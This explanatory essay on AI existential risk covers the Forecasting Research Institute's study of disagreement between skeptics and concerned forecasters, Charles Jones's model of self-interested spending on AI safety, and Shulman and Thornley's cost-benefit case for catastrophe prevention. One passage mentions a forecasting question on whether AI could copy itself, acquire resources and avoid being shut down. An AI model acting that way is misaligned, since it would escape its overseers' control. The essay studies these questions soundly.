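In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

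The groups debated for eight weeks, during which the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
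| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The skeptics and the concerned participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so their disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. Both sides also argued from long chains of conditions. One concerned participant summarized the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong, and argued for the concerned side that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go right.

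Rosenberg and colleagues name society's response as one of four main sources of disagreement. The others are how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. They don't say how much each contributes to the gap between the concerned and skeptical groups' estimates, but a rough calculation suggests a limit on how much the response could explain. If the groups had disagreed only about the response, the skeptics would have had to think society about 170 times less likely to fail than the concerned group did. Even if the concerned group thought failure certain, the skeptics would have had to put its probability at about 0.6%. Hardly anyone trusts governments that much, so the other three must explain a large part of the gap.

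Some participants did change their forecasts because of how they expected people to respond to the risk. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave policy or public attention as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk even more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after admitting that their original model had largely left out regulation, a small instance of sleepwalk bias. That participant expected both the European Union and the United States to adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. So far only the European Union has a binding law of this kind.

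No question that would have an answer by 2030 explained more than about 5–10% of the disagreement. One of the questions that explained the most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The study is less informative about slow-building risk than about extinction. Besides extinction, it counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for a million years. A comfortable society whose people had permanently lost their influence wouldn't qualify. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Ryan Greenblatt considered extinction perhaps five times less likely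 than extremely bad outcomes in general. He also asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that really served them.

A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Some of the forecasters' shorter-term predictions can already be checked. The skeptics came from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave the AI benchmark results that occurred an average chance of only 9.7%. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI may also have overestimated how much time society would have to respond. But their mistake doesn't show they were wrong about how society would use that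 time.

### Whether self-interest would justify paying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much people would pay to reduce the danger if they cared only about themselves. He starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

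In the main version of the model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. By Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile if

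ξ × T × W > 1

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main version, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, W is ten times smaller and the product falls to 0.3, so selfish people should spend nothing.

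In this model, the skeptics' forecast of 0.12%, spread over the rest of the century, would therefore justify no spending, while the concerned group's 20% would justify a lot. An appeal to self-interest still depends on how dangerous AI is, which the two groups dispute. Several skeptics still found their own figures worrying, and one wrote "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The weakest part of the model is ξ, because no one has evidence about how much safety a year's GDP would buy. Jones also doesn't say what to spend the money on. Researchers and computers are in limited supply, so the first billion dollars would probably achieve far more than the hundredth. The formula allows for diminishing returns, but Jones has to assume how quickly they set in.

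We can also learn little from the model about harm that takes a long time to arrive. If the danger is 20 years away, the best share of GDP to spend each year falls to 10.2%, though the spending lasts twice as long. Jones doesn't consider longer delays, which would reduce personal exposure further.

Shulman and Thornley apply the American government's standard cost-benefit test to a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation is deliberately cautious:

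- The measures save an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million each, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later, leaves $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass the test. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so they would gain even if they paid the whole bill. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

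The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and the argument for it is that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of 1,000 worlds like this one. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the itemized costs, compared with up to $10 billion for AI. The AI measures would pay for themselves if they prevented a catastrophe in one of 65,000 such worlds. The required effect is very small, but no experiment could confirm that a program had achieved it. Research meant to improve safety could also increase the danger if it made AI more capable.

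Discounting is a bigger problem for slow-building risk. If the deaths would come in 30 years instead of ten, the $1.27 trillion would shrink to $167 billion at a discount rate of 7%, and the measures would fail the test. They would pass at a rate of 3%, which gives $523 billion. Both analyses also measure harm in deaths, so neither includes any benefit from preventing a future in which people lived long, comfortable lives with no say in how society was run.

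### Why worthwhile spending may not happen

Actual spending is far below what these analyses recommend. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. That is about 0.03% of the roughly $300 billion that 1% of American GDP would provide. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably misses much of what AI companies spend on safety, but even ten times as much spending would be only about 0.3% of that $300 billion.

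Jones's spending model, like his earlier one, has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the competition between AI companies. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes that competition as a classic prisoner's dilemma. He suggests funding safety research with a tax on the chips used for AI, which would make every developer in the country contribute.

Ordinary citizens face the same problem. Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimate that the average American alive today would gain about $1,570 from the measures and pay about $1,210 for them. Someone who spent a year lobbying Congress to adopt them would be only about $360 better off, even if the campaign succeeded. Shulman and Thornley add that people find such catastrophes hard to imagine, and that politicians win few votes by preventing them.

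Governments have a similar incentive to let other governments pay to reduce the risk. On those figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Even a recent disaster doesn't necessarily lead governments to spend enough on prevention. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Based on that figure, Shulman and Thornley calculate that the country could justify spending up to $32 billion a year to reduce the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Although voters had just lived through the pandemic and the remedies were fairly well understood, a law proposed in 2022 included only about $2 billion in new money for prevention, and Congress dropped a further $2.7 billion from another bill.

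Shulman and Thornley still think that people who care about others can overcome these obstacles by campaigning, as environmentalists did. They also think it helps to ask for something familiar, because American agencies have used cost-benefit analysis for major regulations since the 1980s. But Congress decides how much to spend, and it doesn't have to fund a measure just because the measure passes a cost-benefit test.
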